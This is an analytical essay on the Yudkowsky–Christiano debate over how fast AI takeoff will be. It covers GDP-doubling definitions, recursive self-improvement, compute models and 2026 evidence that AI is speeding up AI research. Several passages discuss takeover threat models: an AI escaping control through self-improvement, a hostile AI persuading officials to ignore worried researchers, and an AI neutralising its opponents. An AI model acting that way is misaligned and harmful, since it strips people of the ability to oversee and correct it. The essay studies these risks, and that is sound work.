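Yudkowsky had two reasons for not expecting surprise products. Regulation would keep most of them off the market, and he expected the world-ending system to be special, perhaps the first to find "the real core of generality". He acknowledged that the first reason has limits, saying that if he had to bet on a jump in income he would choose something relatively unregulated, such as Codex or AI companions. In fields like those, Christiano's test is fair, and a long run of smoothly growing products would be evidence against the idea that AI abilities often improve suddenly. The second reason means that the test can't check Yudkowsky's view, because if the decisive threshold comes only once, near the end, ordinary products provide no evidence about it. Christiano accepted that their disagreement might be of this kind, but said that Yudkowsky should then stop claiming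 credit for a worldview that made great predictions.

### Secrets

Yudkowsky added another objection the next afternoon, once he thought he understood the thesis better. He took it from the technology investor Peter Thiel, who believes innovation depends on secrets. *MIRI conversations technology forecasting and gradualism*, an essay on a later conversation in the series, describes such a secret as important information that people could find out but few have. For example, someone believes in a secret if they think running an online bookstore in a certain way will make them extremely rich and nobody else thinks so.

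According to Yudkowsky, the essay describes a world where no secrets about AGI remain. Everyone with money knows which path leads to it and how profitable that path will be, and several of them are already on it. Nobody there could spend $1 billion on computing power for the key path before somebody else had spent $100 million. That claim follows quite closely from Christiano's argument about rival investors. If somebody always spends half as much six months earlier, the $100 million project comes about twenty months before the $1 billion one.

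Yudkowsky had written fiction about a world like this, dath ilan, where vaccine factories stand ready before a pandemic because somebody worked out long ago that they would pay for themselves. Earth had no such factories ready for Covid-19, and he saw no reason to expect more foresight about AGI. The previous night, he had noted that heavy spending on a field does not mean heavy spending on every part of it. Companies were putting billions into better software when DeepMind built AlphaGo, but no other team of about fifteen people with a large company's chips was trying to build anything similar. Similarly, a trillion dollars might go into AI research while the decisive prototype took shape "off to one side".

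He conceded that the first path to AGI might instead extend an approach that had already made people rich and was now full of competitors. It might even, though he found this a bit less likely, be the approach at the center of the competition. But he refused to take this as the starting assumption. Even in chipmaking, where companies invest billions to keep up with each other, he thought that the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC had an advantage its rivals didn't share, and that Intel had had one before it.

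Yudkowsky was right that Christiano's conclusion depends on crowded investment, as Christiano had said in the chat. But a reader pointed out in a comment on *Yudkowsky and Christiano* that a slow takeoff is compatible with plenty of secrets. It rules out only a single secret big enough to take the world from 30% annual growth to machinery enclosing the sun. Many medium-sized secrets, each worth perhaps $1 billion and discovered by different groups, would still produce accelerating growth. Suppose overwhelming AI is a million times as productive as the AI before it. If one discovery supplied that whole increase, the result would be Yudkowsky's takeoff. Twelve discoveries, four months apart, that each roughly tripled productivity would supply the same increase over about four years. How sudden the takeoff is therefore depends on how much of the increase the biggest remaining secret would supply,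 and neither the essay nor the reply offers a way to estimate that.

Christiano had given two reasons in the chat for thinking it small. Yudkowsky had imagined an AI system that starts to work only when someone tells its builders about a trick such as batch normalization, which makes neural networks easier to train. Christiano agreed that this would happen "all the time" to individual projects, but he did not expect it at the frontier, where the leading projects have already found the easy improvements. He also doubted that any technology could help with general problem-solving and yet be useless for everything else people do with machine learning, because "it's all the same stuff". If that is true, the decisive prototype can't be very different from commercial machine learning, since whatever makes it powerful would already be improving commercial products. But this is a judgement about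 how AI works, which economics alone can't establish. Christiano also said he would move towards Yudkowsky's view if people spent $1 trillion on AI research in a single year, after a total of $100 billion in all the years before.

According to a later reply to *Foom and doom 1*, progress would be gradual even if somebody found an entirely new approach. The approach would still take a reasonable amount of time to pass through the human range, and it would probably first work at enormous computational scale. On this view, more than a year before anyone can train a superintelligence on a single gaming graphics card, someone will use a much bigger cluster to train a system that automates large parts of AI research. This makes an overnight leap less likely, but it helps the rest of the world only if the discovery gets out. If one company keeps the approach to itself, the intermediate stage happens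 inside that company, and its competitors have no weaker version to sell.

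## Defining slow takeoff by how fast the world economy doubles

Christiano defined the speed of takeoff by the growth of world output, which he considered a good indicator of AI's other effects, including military advantage. By his definition, a takeoff is slow if world output doubles over "a complete 4 year interval" before the first one-year interval in which it doubles. Similarly, an 8-year doubling should come before the first 2-year doubling, and so on for other pairs.

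### The arithmetic

An economy that doubles in T years at a steady rate grows by 2^(1/T) − 1 each year. For T = 4, this is 18.9%.

| Time to double | Steady growth per year |
|---|---|
| 23 years | 3% |
| 8 years | 9.1% |
| 4 years | 18.9% |
| 2 years | 41% |
| 1 year | 100% |

Growth need not be steady for a takeoff to count as slow. If output grows by 10%, 15%, 22% and 30% in four successive years, it slightly more than doubles, so the takeoff is slow even if output doubles again in the fifth year. If output instead grows by 3% a year for four years, it rises by less than 13% in total, and the takeoff is fast if output then doubles in the fifth year.

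Paths near the boundary between slow and fast takeoff can look similar. Growth of 10%, 15%, 20% and 25% in four successive years multiplies output by about 1.9, just short of a doubling. If output then doubled in the next year, this would count as a fast takeoff, even though the growth of the previous four years would itself have been unprecedented.

AI can also improve steadily and still fail the test. According to *A “slow takeoff” might still look fast*, the part of the economy that AI drives may be too small to matter until shortly before it dominates the rest. Christiano replied in a comment with a simple model in which total output is the sum of human and AI output. If AI output triples every year, the total first doubles within a year when AI output goes from equaling human output to three times as much. Over the previous four years, AI output has risen from almost nothing to the human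 level. That alone nearly doubles the total, and ordinary growth in human output completes the doubling.

The result depends heavily on the assumption that AI output triples each year. Suppose human output grows by 3% a year. If AI output triples each year, total output rises about 2.2-fold in the four years before the one-year doubling begins, so takeoff is slow. If AI output quadruples each year, the total rises by only about two-thirds, and takeoff is fast. The dividing line is roughly 3.2-fold growth a year. Christiano thought AI output was already growing more than threefold a year when he wrote the comment, but he expected limits such as the supply of computers to make takeoff slower than the model implies.

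### When the four years have to end

The definition does not make clear whether the four-year interval must end before the one-year interval begins, or only before the one-year interval ends. AI Impacts' *Precedents for economic n-year doubling before 4n-year doubling* (2020) uses the first, stricter reading. Metaculus' *Will a 8-year gross world product doubling complete before a 2-year doubling* (2022), a question on a public forecasting site, uses the second.

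Under the looser reading, almost any takeoff counts as slow. On the path with four years of 3% growth and a doubling in the fifth, if growth is even through that last year, a four-year window ending in mid-November of the fifth year already contains a doubling. It includes most of the jump and about three years of ordinary growth. The four-year doubling is therefore complete about seven weeks before the one-year doubling, so the takeoff counts as slow. The same happens whenever output has grown at all over the three years before the jump. Christiano's claim that people would have years of warning depends on the stricter reading, which he also uses in his model with the tripling.

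AI Impacts applied the stricter reading to estimates of world output that reach deep into prehistory, looking for any doubling more than four times as fast as every earlier one. It found two. Output doubled between 4000 and 3000 BC, having never before doubled in 4,000 years or less. It also doubled between 10,000 and 4000 BC, around the beginning of farming, most likely having never before doubled in 24,000 years or less. The Industrial Revolution counts as slow. Christiano had meant his threshold to be beyond any historical precedent, and he accepted that he had been wrong about this, though he doubted the early numbers. His doubt was reasonable, since the numbers appear to come mostly from population estimates, with output per person assumed to be nearly constant. A revised guess about the population in 4000 BC could remove one of the two cases.

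Forecasters gave Christiano's own wording a 57% chance in Metaculus' *Will there be a complete 4 year interval* (2018), and gave the version with eight and two years 61%. They gave only a 43% chance that world output will double within any four-year interval before 2050, in Kiely's *Will there be a 4 year interval in which world output doubles* (2020). A one-year doubling before 2050 would almost certainly produce a four-year doubling too, so the 43% includes both fast and slow takeoffs. The 57% is consistent with it only if forecasters expect some of the doublings after 2050, or are judging which will come first on the assumption that both happen.

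### Houses, vaccines and open borders

In Yudkowsky and Christiano, Yudkowsky said that if an AI consuming the solar system within days counts as the first one-year doubling, there would be no four-year doubling before it. He called this "massively overdetermined". He argued that Christiano's scenario required both the "specific miracle" of an AI that could double the economy but not build its own successor, and people adopting that AI almost everywhere.

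Yudkowsky put most weight on adoption, because he thought a lack of permission was the main limit on growth in rich countries. "If doubling GDP is such a big deal ..." he wrote. Governments could already do both and have chosen not to, and he expected them to ban AIs from building houses as well. Vaccine approval already took far longer than vaccine design. He thought flawless machine translation might come years before AGI but would leave most barriers to trade and migration in place, because language is not the only reason they exist. The company that ends the world might be able to build a true self-driving car with the same technology, but the world would end a few years before regulators would have approved the car.

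Yudkowsky thought the economy "rejects improvement based on small amounts of cleverness" and rewards only cleverness great enough to get around the rules, as Bitcoin's inventor did. He therefore expected world output to stay on trend until the end. He thought output tends to return to trend after ordinary shocks, but would not do so once an AGI had its own molecular machinery. He could imagine one way for fairly crude AI to pass Christiano's test, though he said everyone would still die. A group might use a language model on Twitter to persuade voters in a few developed countries to accept open borders and new housing, and so double world output over four years.

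Yudkowsky asked Christiano where there was room for an AI revolution short of an AI that could overthrow governments. Christiano listed "factories, solar panels, robots, semiconductors, mining equipment, power lines", and then computers and everything else that goes into a data centre. Some countries might refuse to build these things, but he thought it improbable that the whole world would. Yudkowsky replied that the whole developed world rejects open borders, and that its regulators all make the same mistakes "with an almost perfect precision".

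Yudkowsky was right that many countries can keep the same costly policy for decades. But immigration policy is a poor guide to how governments will treat chip factories, which several of them pay companies to build. Christiano's argument also required only some countries to allow chip factories, because a factory in one country can supply the others.

Whether these industries could double world output depends on their initial size. If they make up 10% of output and everything else grows by 3% a year, they would have to grow nearly tenfold to double the total in four years, or about 77% a year. If they make up 30%, they would have to grow fourfold, or about 42% a year. Neither case requires looser rules on building houses, but both require growth far beyond an ordinary boom. Christiano was thinking on this scale. He put Google at 1% of the US economy, and in his scenario it and its peers would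 reach 10 to 20%. Shulman made a fuller case, sector by sector, the following week.

### The bet on 10% growth

On 14 September, Christiano suggested a test that could be settled sooner. He thought it very likely that world output would grow by 10% in some year before the world ended, though this might happen too late to be of much help. At 10% a year, output doubles in a little over seven years, so one such year would be an early sign of a slow takeoff.

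Yudkowsky thought it would be "genuinely hard" for the world economy to grow 10% in a year. In his example of how it might happen, somebody got GPT-4 well before any political opponents did and used it to fake public support for building housing. He wanted to exclude a year whose 10% growth was only on paper because it followed a pandemic year with no growth. He also wanted to check how much world growth normally varied, since he remembered the current rate as 5% and Christiano put it at 3 to 4%. Growth of 10% was possible under his model, but if it clearly came from AI being everywhere, he was willing to say that it sounded much more like Christiano's forecast coming true.

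The bet was hard to arrange because Christiano could win as soon as a good year came, while Yudkowsky could win only if the world ended without one. "You don't get to win until doom", Christiano told him, and at that point nobody could pay or collect. Christiano said they should formalise the bet at some point, but would also need a way for Yudkowsky to get credit. They then stopped discussing it for the night.

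A loan would have solved the payment problem. Suppose, with invented numbers, that Christiano gives a year of 10% growth an 80% chance and Yudkowsky gives it 20%. Christiano pays Yudkowsky $100 now, and Yudkowsky repays him with a larger sum if the year arrives. Ignoring interest, both expect to gain if the repayment is between $125 and $500. But the loan would not have shown whose forecast was better. Yudkowsky would keep the money if growth never reached 10%, whether because of regulation, disappointing technology or the end of the world, and he had forecast only the last of these.

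He also found all this attention to GDP "pretty alien", and suspected that it concealed an important disagreement.

### Kokotajlo's case against GDP

Daniel Kokotajlo, who was responsible for the AI Impacts study of past doublings, had already argued that world output was the wrong thing to watch. He cared about the point of no return, when people lose most of their ability to reduce the risk from AI. This might come well before any visible catastrophe. Faster growth and the point of no return would both result from AI's abilities, but perhaps from different abilities and after different delays, so he thought anyone who expected them to arrive together had to explain why.

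The point of no return could come before the world economy speeds up, for several reasons. To speed up the whole economy, AI probably has to do many people's jobs more cheaply than they do. An AI that costs a million dollars a day to run can't do that, but it could still direct a political faction. Companies need years to design, test and mass-produce new goods, and a political or military takeover might take less time. Even without a takeover, a hostile AI might bring about the point of no return just by persuading officials to keep ignoring a small group of worried researchers. Rival superpowers might also keep their best AI off the market, so research would accelerate but sales would not.

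Kokotajlo's historical precedent was European expansion. By 1700 European powers ruled most of the Americas and dominated the oceans, but world growth did not really pick up until around 1850. A commenter objected that growth was already unusual by 1700, citing world population growth of 0.09% a year from 1000 to 1500 and 0.18% a year from 1500 to 1700. Kokotajlo conceded that this made the precedent weaker than he had thought.

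He also described two futures that he thought Christiano's test would classify wrongly. In one, companies earn a great deal from weaker AI and everybody is alarmed about what is coming, but new technology takes years to spread. Growth then jumps from 3% to 300% a year without stopping at 30%, so the takeoff is fast by Christiano's definition despite the warning. In the other, a government takes over the country's major computing centres and quickly builds a human-level AI that costs $10,000 per hour of thought. The AI soon neutralises its opponents, but it is too expensive to transform the economy at once. Output doubles over four years before it doubles in one, so the takeoff counts as slow.

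Price changes create another problem, even if everyone adopts AI immediately. Suppose people spend half their money on things that AI can make and half on things that it can't. If AI makes the first half ten times cheaper, the same purchases cost 55% as much as before, and real income rises by about 82%. If AI makes it ten thousand times cheaper, real income not quite doubles. A thousandfold difference in what AI can do raises real income by only about a tenth, at least when statisticians value output with a fixed basket of goods.

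Kokotajlo wanted a measure of conditions in the period before the point of no return. It would have to track whether people had smaller failures to learn from, and whether the leading AIs were really different systems or copies of one model with minor changes. It would also cover how many people were seriously worried, how many projects were near the front, and how strange the world had become. Such a measure is much closer to what matters to someone trying to prevent a disaster, but he admitted that it is also much harder to score. People who disagree about takeoff would probably disagree about how strange the world was. Kokotajlo accepted a reader's suggestion that AI companies' share prices would be a significantly better indicator than world output, though still not a great one.

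According to Kokotajlo, Christiano still expected growth to accelerate before the point of no return, because companies would develop AI products much faster than earlier kinds of product. They could then put each generation to work in the months or years before a substantially better one appeared. This reasonably answers the point about deployment, but it does little to address hoarded technology or AI that is too expensive for ordinary work, and those cases are enough to make world output an unreliable warning.

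### World growth to late 2026

Official statistics show no sign of either doubling. World output grew by roughly 6% in 2021 as it recovered from the pandemic, the kind of rebound Yudkowsky wanted to exclude from the bet. It has grown by between 3 and 4% in each year since.

The 2024 figure below comes from the *World Economic Outlook, October 2025* (2025) by the International Monetary Fund (IMF), which publishes the most widely used estimates of world growth. The IMF's later figures come from 后 (2026), *IMF：全球经济增速较去年下调至3.1%，通胀风险重燃*, an article from the Chinese business news outlet Yicai. The forecasts by the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, come from Xinhua's *Global economic growth projected at 3.2 pct in 2026* (2026).

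| Year | IMF | OECD |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 3.3% | – |
| 2025 | 3.5% | – |
| 2026 (forecast) | 3.1% | 3.2% |
| 2027 (forecast) | 3.4% | 3.3% |
| 2028 (forecast) | – | 3.3% |

On these IMF figures, output will have grown by about 14% over the four years to the end of 2027, compared with the 100% needed for a slow takeoff. Annual growth over that period is also below the IMF's average for 2000 to 2019, which NCB Capital Markets' *IMF Cuts the Outlook for Global Growth* gives as 3.7%.

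The IMF and the OECD both credit the boom in AI investment with supporting growth in 2026, when war in the Middle East pushed up energy prices. But the IMF said that AI's effect so far had been to increase demand, through spending on hardware and infrastructure, and that it remained to be seen whether higher productivity would follow. The OECD estimated that AI could add 0.2 to 0.6 percentage points a year to productivity growth if people use it more widely and intensively. Even if the upper figure fed fully into output, growth would rise from 3.3% to 3.9%, and the economy would double in about 18 years instead of about 21. Doubling in four years would require raising annual growth by more than 15 percentage points.

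The growth figures alone barely favour either forecast. Yudkowsky expected ordinary growth until the end, and Christiano also expected it for as long as AI remained a small part of the economy. Christiano's forecast was about the order of two events that have not happened, so none of this refutes it.

The figures show that AI can improve enormously and attract a great deal of money while world growth hardly changes. Yudkowsky was right to expect a long delay before AI's abilities showed up in GDP, but the OECD's evidence suggests a different cause from the one he stressed. Fewer than 10% of individuals use AI every day, and most firms that have adopted it have not yet reorganised their work around it. Those firms are free to use AI but are slow to change, and this delay may shrink as the systems improve. The growth that AI has produced so far has come largely from building computers and data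 centres, as Christiano predicted.

Each year of ordinary growth also means that output must grow faster in the remaining years for a takeoff by any given date to be slow. Suppose the first one-year doubling begins in January 2030. The takeoff is slow only if output doubles over some four-year interval before then, most plausibly 2026 to 2029. If growth is 3.1% in 2026 and 3.4% in 2027, output must then grow by about 37% a year in 2028 and 2029. Anyone who expects superintelligence that soon should probably expect a fast takeoff by Christiano's definition, however gradually AI itself improves. Christiano accepted something similar in 2021, when Yudkowsky asked him what would follow if "all hell breaks loose in 2025". Christiano said his prediction would have been wrong if that meant machinery enclosing the sun, rather than just things feeling crazy.

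## Whether AI will already have sped up AI research before it can improve itself

Better AI should affect AI research sooner than it affects the world economy, because the people who build AI systems are usually the first to use them and don't need a regulator's permission. Christiano's case against a sudden takeoff relied heavily on AI research. He expected AI to make it much faster while people were still doing a good deal of the work, so an AI that could improve itself unaided would arrive after earlier AI had already sped up the field.

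### The crossover argument

In Yudkowsky and Christiano, Christiano described research progress as the sum of what people contribute and what AI contributes. AI's contribution starts small but grows faster, and the two are equal at the crossover point. He said one can estimate how far away takeoff is from that point by asking how long AI would take to double its impact, which he put at about a year rather than weeks.

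Suppose that people's contribution stays at 1 and AI's doubles every year. Two years before the crossover, AI adds 25% to the speed of research, and one year before it adds 50%. At the crossover research runs at twice its old speed, and a year later at three times, which would be hard for researchers to miss. If AI's contribution doubled every month instead, it would add less than 2% six months before the crossover. The argument therefore works only if AI's contribution grows fairly slowly as well as smoothly. Christiano thought it would, because he expected progress at the crossover to be about as fast as in 2021, unless research spending was rising much faster by then.

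He asked Yudkowsky why AI should overtake people only once it could double its abilities in ten seconds. People take about a year to double theirs, so an AI that took six months would already have overtaken them.

A week later, in Christiano, Cotra and Yudkowsky, he gave numbers for this. While people do the research, AI output doubles once a year. After AI takes over, the next doubling takes six months, the one after that three months, and so on. The doublings after the takeover add up to 6 + 3 + 1.5 + … = 12 months. The first ten, a thousandfold increase, would take all but about nine hours of that year. In practice some physical limit would end the series, but even with growth accelerating this way, roughly a year would pass between AI taking over the research and AI becoming overwhelmingly powerful.

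Christiano considered this the most extreme fast takeoff that was plausible. It assumes that AI can replace human researchers perfectly and that earlier AI has had no effect on the physical economy. He thought this combination was unlikely "but at least coherent". He allowed that takeoff could be faster if self-improvement were like Go, where a large company replaced a few individuals within a few years. A late rush of human investment could then shorten the one-year doublings before AI took over. Yudkowsky replied that his view permitted this but did not depend on it.

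### From infinity to a finite number

Christiano makes the same argument in another form with a curve in which the time an AI needs to foom halves each year. Shrinking that time from two years, or roughly 17,500 hours, to two hours takes about 13 halvings, and so about 13 years.

The same curve determines how long the first completed foom would last. Suppose the time an AI needs to foom halves every year, and somebody starts each AI on self-improvement as soon as it exists. An AI built in year zero that needs four years finishes in year four. The next year's AI needs two years and finishes in year three. The AI built a year after that needs one year and also finishes in year three, and every later one finishes after that. If AIs arrive continuously rather than once a year, the first to finish is one that takes about 1.44 times the halving time, which here is about 17 months. For a two-hour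 foom to finish first, the time would have to be halving roughly every 83 minutes.

Yudkowsky denied that the curve exists over most of this range, because an AI below some threshold never fooms and its time to foom is therefore infinite. Cotra suggested that the two men's real disagreement was about how this time falls as AI improves. Both accepted that it is infinite for weak enough systems and finite for strong enough ones, but Yudkowsky expected it to drop from infinity to a fairly small number, while Christiano expected it to drop to a large number and then keep falling. Christiano agreed that this was "probably the main important disagreement".

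The argument that slower AI will come first fails if, as in Cotra's version, the time to foom falls from infinity straight to two weeks. No AI that would take two years ever exists, and smooth progress after the drop gives no warning. Christiano needed the threshold at which AI can foom at all to be low, and he thought it probably was. He said he expected GPT-5 to foom if someone asked it to, though it would "take a long time". He also said that turning such a system into a self-improver would be a big engineering project, and that nobody would bother because the result would be uselessly slow. His claim is nearly impossible to check, because nobody has reason to run the only direct test.

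Yudkowsky expected AI to speed up AI research only a little before it could improve itself. He reasoned that once researchers have a working artificial mind, they can make it 100 times as large by using 100 times as many chips, and run some of its thoughts 10,000 times as fast as ours. The result could easily have more brainpower than went into designing it. If a team of 100 people builds an AI that can do everything one of them can, but 10,000 times as fast, the laboratory has gained the equivalent of 100 such teams. A slightly less capable AI that always gets stuck partway through a project might be worth very little on its own.

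The gain from crossing the threshold depends on how much computing power the first such AI needs to run. If one copy working at human speed occupies all the laboratory's chips, crossing the threshold adds a single researcher. Christiano implied something like this when he argued in his essay that the first universal systems would be slow and expensive. Modern language models don't fit that picture very well, because training one takes far more computing power than running a copy, so a company with enough computing power to train a model can run a great many copies. But the company could also run many copies of the slightly worse AI and have people help them when they got stuck. Yudkowsky's jump is large only if the copies would need help too often, or if helping them would be too difficult, for this to be worthwhile.

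### The chain reaction

Yudkowsky compared self-improvement to a nuclear chain reaction, contrasting a neutron multiplication factor of 0.999 with one of 1.001. These numbers make the comparison testable.

When a neutron splits an atom in a nuclear pile, the atom releases more neutrons, which may split other atoms. The multiplication factor, k, is the average number of neutrons in the next generation per neutron in the current one. The two cases below both start with one neutron.

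| | k = 0.999 | k = 1.001 |
|---|---|---|
| Neutrons in generation 100 | 0.90 | 1.11 |
| Neutrons in generation 1,000 | 0.37 | 2.7 |
| Neutrons in generation 10,000 | 0.00005 | 22,000 |
| Total over all generations | 1,000 | No limit |

The comparison supports Yudkowsky on the eventual outcome. If k is the number of further improvements an AI finds because of each one it has already made, whether k exceeds 1 matters enormously in the long run.

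But growth can still be slow after the factor passes 1. At k = 1.001, the number of neutrons doubles every 693 generations. In a bomb, where a generation lasts around a hundredth of a millionth of a second, that is very quick. If an AI took three months to turn one improvement into the next, a doubling would take 173 years at the same k, or about five months if k were 1.5. So the speed of a foom depends on how long a generation lasts and how far the factor rises above 1, and the comparison gives no information about either.

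The analogy also implies some warning if k rises gradually. When k is below 1, each improvement that people make still sets off a short chain of others, for a total of 1/(1 − k) improvements including the first. At k = 0.5 AI doubles what people achieve, and at k = 0.9 it multiplies it by ten, given enough time for the chains to finish. If k rose by 0.1 a year, AI would be doubling people's output five years before any chain could sustain itself, which is quite close to Christiano's crossover. A sudden foom requires k to jump over most of this range or move through it very fast. Yudkowsky noted that there had been an almost self-sustaining pile before the first self-sustaining one, "one hour earlier". The gap was that short because the pile was already complete and its builders were withdrawing a control rod in steps. The dispute is over whether AI developers will move through the same range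 in hours, months or years.

### What would go on the vertical axis

All this assumes that AI progress has a speed. Christiano asked whether one could measure how fast researchers were improving their systems. Yudkowsky said obviously not, and asked, "What would even be the Y-axis on that graph?" He had a rough feeling that progress had been faster in 2015–2017 than in 2018–2020, but he would have had to answer "I dunno" if a sceptic had asked what exactly was faster.

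Christiano offered two measures and correctly predicted that Yudkowsky would not like them. One was how quickly the computing power needed for a given task falls as technology improves. In the later conversation, he cited figures showing that the computing power needed for image recognition had halved in a little over a year. He expected the computing power needed for an AI to foom to fall more slowly than that. The other was how fast the quality of AI's output, or its revenue, rises when spending is held constant. Yudkowsky thought the first measure would be "cool" to have but not obviously relevant to anything important.

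Yudkowsky's doubt still seems reasonable. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, argues that there is still no good vertical axis for plotting AI capability. On a good one, each extra unit would always stand for the same amount of improvement, as with degrees Celsius. Existing measures are related to capability, but the relationship may be badly distorted. A doubling in "AI output" could therefore be a big or small change, depending on the measure.

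AI companies have meanwhile been looking for their own measure of AI progress. In November 2026 Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, published the company's record of pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text before its makers train it to do anything else. He proposed using this loss to set common limits on AI development. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, released the same record for Anthropic in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). Kaplan considers loss an excellent research tool but a flawed basis for limits, because it does not depend on the second stage of training, in which models learn to solve science problems and write code. A model could thus become much better at AI research with no change in its loss.

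The crossover argument can work without a good axis if we measure speed in time. AI has doubled the speed of research if a laboratory takes six months to build a system that would have taken it a year without AI. People then only have to judge whether two systems are about equally good. But nobody can observe how far the laboratory would have got without AI, and this problem recurs in attempts to measure the speed-up.

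### Journal editors and other bottlenecks

Yudkowsky also asked what would count as doubling the speed of research. He asked whether it would be enough if an old-fashioned algorithm helped lay out Google's AI chips, and those chips let people write a paper in one month instead of two. Christiano said the whole field had to move twice as fast. When Yudkowsky asked whether that included the journal editors, Christiano said he meant overall output, with whatever bottlenecks exist in practice.

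The requirement is hard to meet. If AI does 90% of the work a hundred times as fast and the other 10% takes as long as before, the whole job goes only about nine times as fast. If AI can do only half of the work, it can at most double the overall speed, however fast it does that half.

Yudkowsky concluded that if a human gatekeeper came to limit progress, Christiano's condition could never be met. Christiano agreed and said that in that case he would have been wrong. He thought a hard takeoff very likely if people refused to use AI in AI research, or couldn't, for reasons unrelated to its abilities, and then one day became willing. This concession is important because a company that keeps people in charge of each step for safety, while its systems keep improving, is setting up a sudden acceleration when it or a competitor drops the rule.

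Christiano otherwise expected bottlenecks to make the transition more gradual. He thought that because people and AI are good at different things, they would do AI research faster together than AI would alone, even for some time after AI could do it without people. He added that he and Yudkowsky would disagree even without this benefit.

### Models of takeoff since 2021

Tom Davidson, a researcher at Open Philanthropy, turned much of this into an economic model in 2023. The slides *What does a compute centric perspective say about AI takeoff speeds?* describe its structure. In the model, an AI's ability depends on the effective compute used to train it, which is computing power multiplied by the quality of the algorithms. More able AI automates more tasks, which attracts investment, makes chips cheaper and improves algorithms, and these lead to better AI. Davidson defines takeoff as the time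 between AI that could do 20% of the world's economic tasks, weighted by their value in 2022, and AI that could do all of them.

The length of takeoff is then the extra effective compute needed divided by the yearly growth in effective compute, both in orders of magnitude. Davidson's median guess was that the more capable AI would need about 3.5 orders of magnitude more, or roughly 3,000 times as much. He expected effective compute to grow by 1.3 orders of magnitude a year, or about twentyfold, which gives a takeoff of nearly three years. His aggressive assumptions gave six months and his conservative ones 16 years.

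| Orders of magnitude per year | Decade before the model | During takeoff |
|---|---|---|
| More spending | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| Cheaper computing | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| Better algorithms | 0.4 | 0.8 |
| Total | 1.0 | 1.3 |

AI's help with research doubles the rates for computing and algorithms in this table, while spending grows more slowly as it approaches its limits. Without that help, the total would be 0.8, and takeoff would last a little over four years instead of nearly three. The help therefore affects the result less than the guess about how much additional effective compute is needed, which could plausibly be from one to eight orders of magnitude. Davidson also thought it more likely than not that superintelligence would follow within 12 months of full automation.

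The result resembles Christiano's expectations, but it is weak evidence against Yudkowsky because the model assumes that AI improves continuously and that companies use each system as soon as they have developed it. The slides list both assumptions among the model's limitations, and Yudkowsky disputed both. The model does show that a takeoff without any jumps can still be over in a few years, or even months.

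Later work concentrated on algorithms, because AI can improve them without waiting for new chip factories. *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, from the research organisation Forethought, argues that once AI can fully automate AI research, better software could plausibly keep speeding up progress even if the supply of hardware stopped growing. The main obstacle is that experiments need chips. Forethought expects this to slow progress but finds plausible ways around it, since better algorithms have also reduced the computing power that experiments need.

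Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a formula that can help estimate how much the obstacle matters. In the formula, software progress is proportional to research labour to the power 0.55, multiplied by research computing power to the power 0.45. Suppose AI does all the labour, so that labour doubles whenever software does, and the number of chips stays fixed. Each doubling of software then takes 68% as long as the previous one, compared with 50% in Christiano's series. If ideas also become harder to find, the percentage is higher.

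| Length of each doubling compared with the last | Time for ten doublings, if the first takes six months |
|---|---|
| 50% (Christiano's series) | 12 months |
| 68% (fixed supply of chips) | 18 months |
| 90% | 39 months |
| 100% | 60 months |
| 110% | 96 months |

Like the nuclear pile, this process has a threshold, at 100%. Below it the doublings speed up without limit, and above it they slow down. But over a thousandfold improvement, values just below and just above the threshold give fairly similar results. A takeoff measured in days would require a first doubling far shorter than six months.

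According to Davidson's slides, better algorithms accounted for about 40% of the growth in effective compute in the decade before his model, so much of the past progress came from the kind of work that AI could take over. Davidson also listed a shortage of computing power for experiments as one reason to expect slower progress after full automation.

### Evidence that AI is speeding up AI research

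Controlled trials give the clearest evidence about cause and effect, though not about AI researchers specifically. In early 2025 METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, recruited 16 experienced programmers who worked on open-source projects they knew well, and randomly decided whether they could use AI on each of 246 tasks. They took 19% longer on the tasks where AI was allowed. They had expected AI to make them 24% faster, and afterwards still believed it had made them about 20% faster. A follow-up later that year suggested that returning participants were now about 18% quicker with AI, but the margin of error included no effect. By then many programmers were avoiding tasks they might have had to do without AI, so the trial probably missed the work where AI helped most.

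The systems in those trials are long out of date, but the gap between people's impressions and the measured times is still a reason to distrust surveys of researchers. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) includes such surveys among its measures. OpenAI also estimated how often its agents, AI systems that carry out tasks on their own, finish a research task without help. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives the main figures.

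| Time the task would take a person | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% |

Success rates in October ranged from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that serves finished models to users. This unevenness is to be expected if, as Christiano argued, people and AI complement each other. People spend more time on the parts that AI does badly, and those parts increasingly determine how fast the research goes. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that OpenAI says people are still central to AI development, while some researchers use up to $23,000 worth of coding agents a day.

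These success rates don't translate directly into a speed-up. If agents did 46% of all research work instantly and at no cost, and people did the rest as before, research would go 1.85 times as fast. The real figure could be lower because people have to check the agents' work and fix failures, or higher because agents run experiments that nobody would otherwise have had time for. OpenAI had earlier reported that its agents ran for 3.1 eight-hour workdays for every day its researchers worked. *OpenAI now runs 3.1 AI-agent workdays for every human research day* (Popular AI, 2026) pointed out that this measures how long the agents run, not how much they discover.

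An outside assessment of Anthropic comes closer to measuring the quantity Christiano had in mind. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) drew on extensive access to the company. Tadepalli reports that METR found research there had accelerated over the past year and credited AI with 80% of the acceleration. But outsiders can't check this properly, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Much of that evidence could also be interpreted in more than one way, and researchers at both organisations were very unsure how to combine it.

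Tadepalli thinks 80% is too high, because a company whose researchers become more productive will also buy more chips for their experiments. By the formula above, quadrupling research labour with the same chips makes progress about 2.1 times as fast, while quadrupling both makes it four times as fast. Allowing for the extra chips, Tadepalli puts AI's share of the acceleration below 50%. The two figures partly measure different things, since one can reasonably count the extra chips as an indirect effect of AI if Anthropic bought them because AI had made its researchers more productive. Either way, doubling the speed of research through labour alone would require about 3.5 times as much labour, so an AI that makes researchers twice as productive is still well short of Christiano's condition.

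Faster improvement in AI systems doesn't by itself show that AI sped up the research. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong signs of acceleration in three of four measures, which it attributed to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. People could have produced that acceleration without help from AI.

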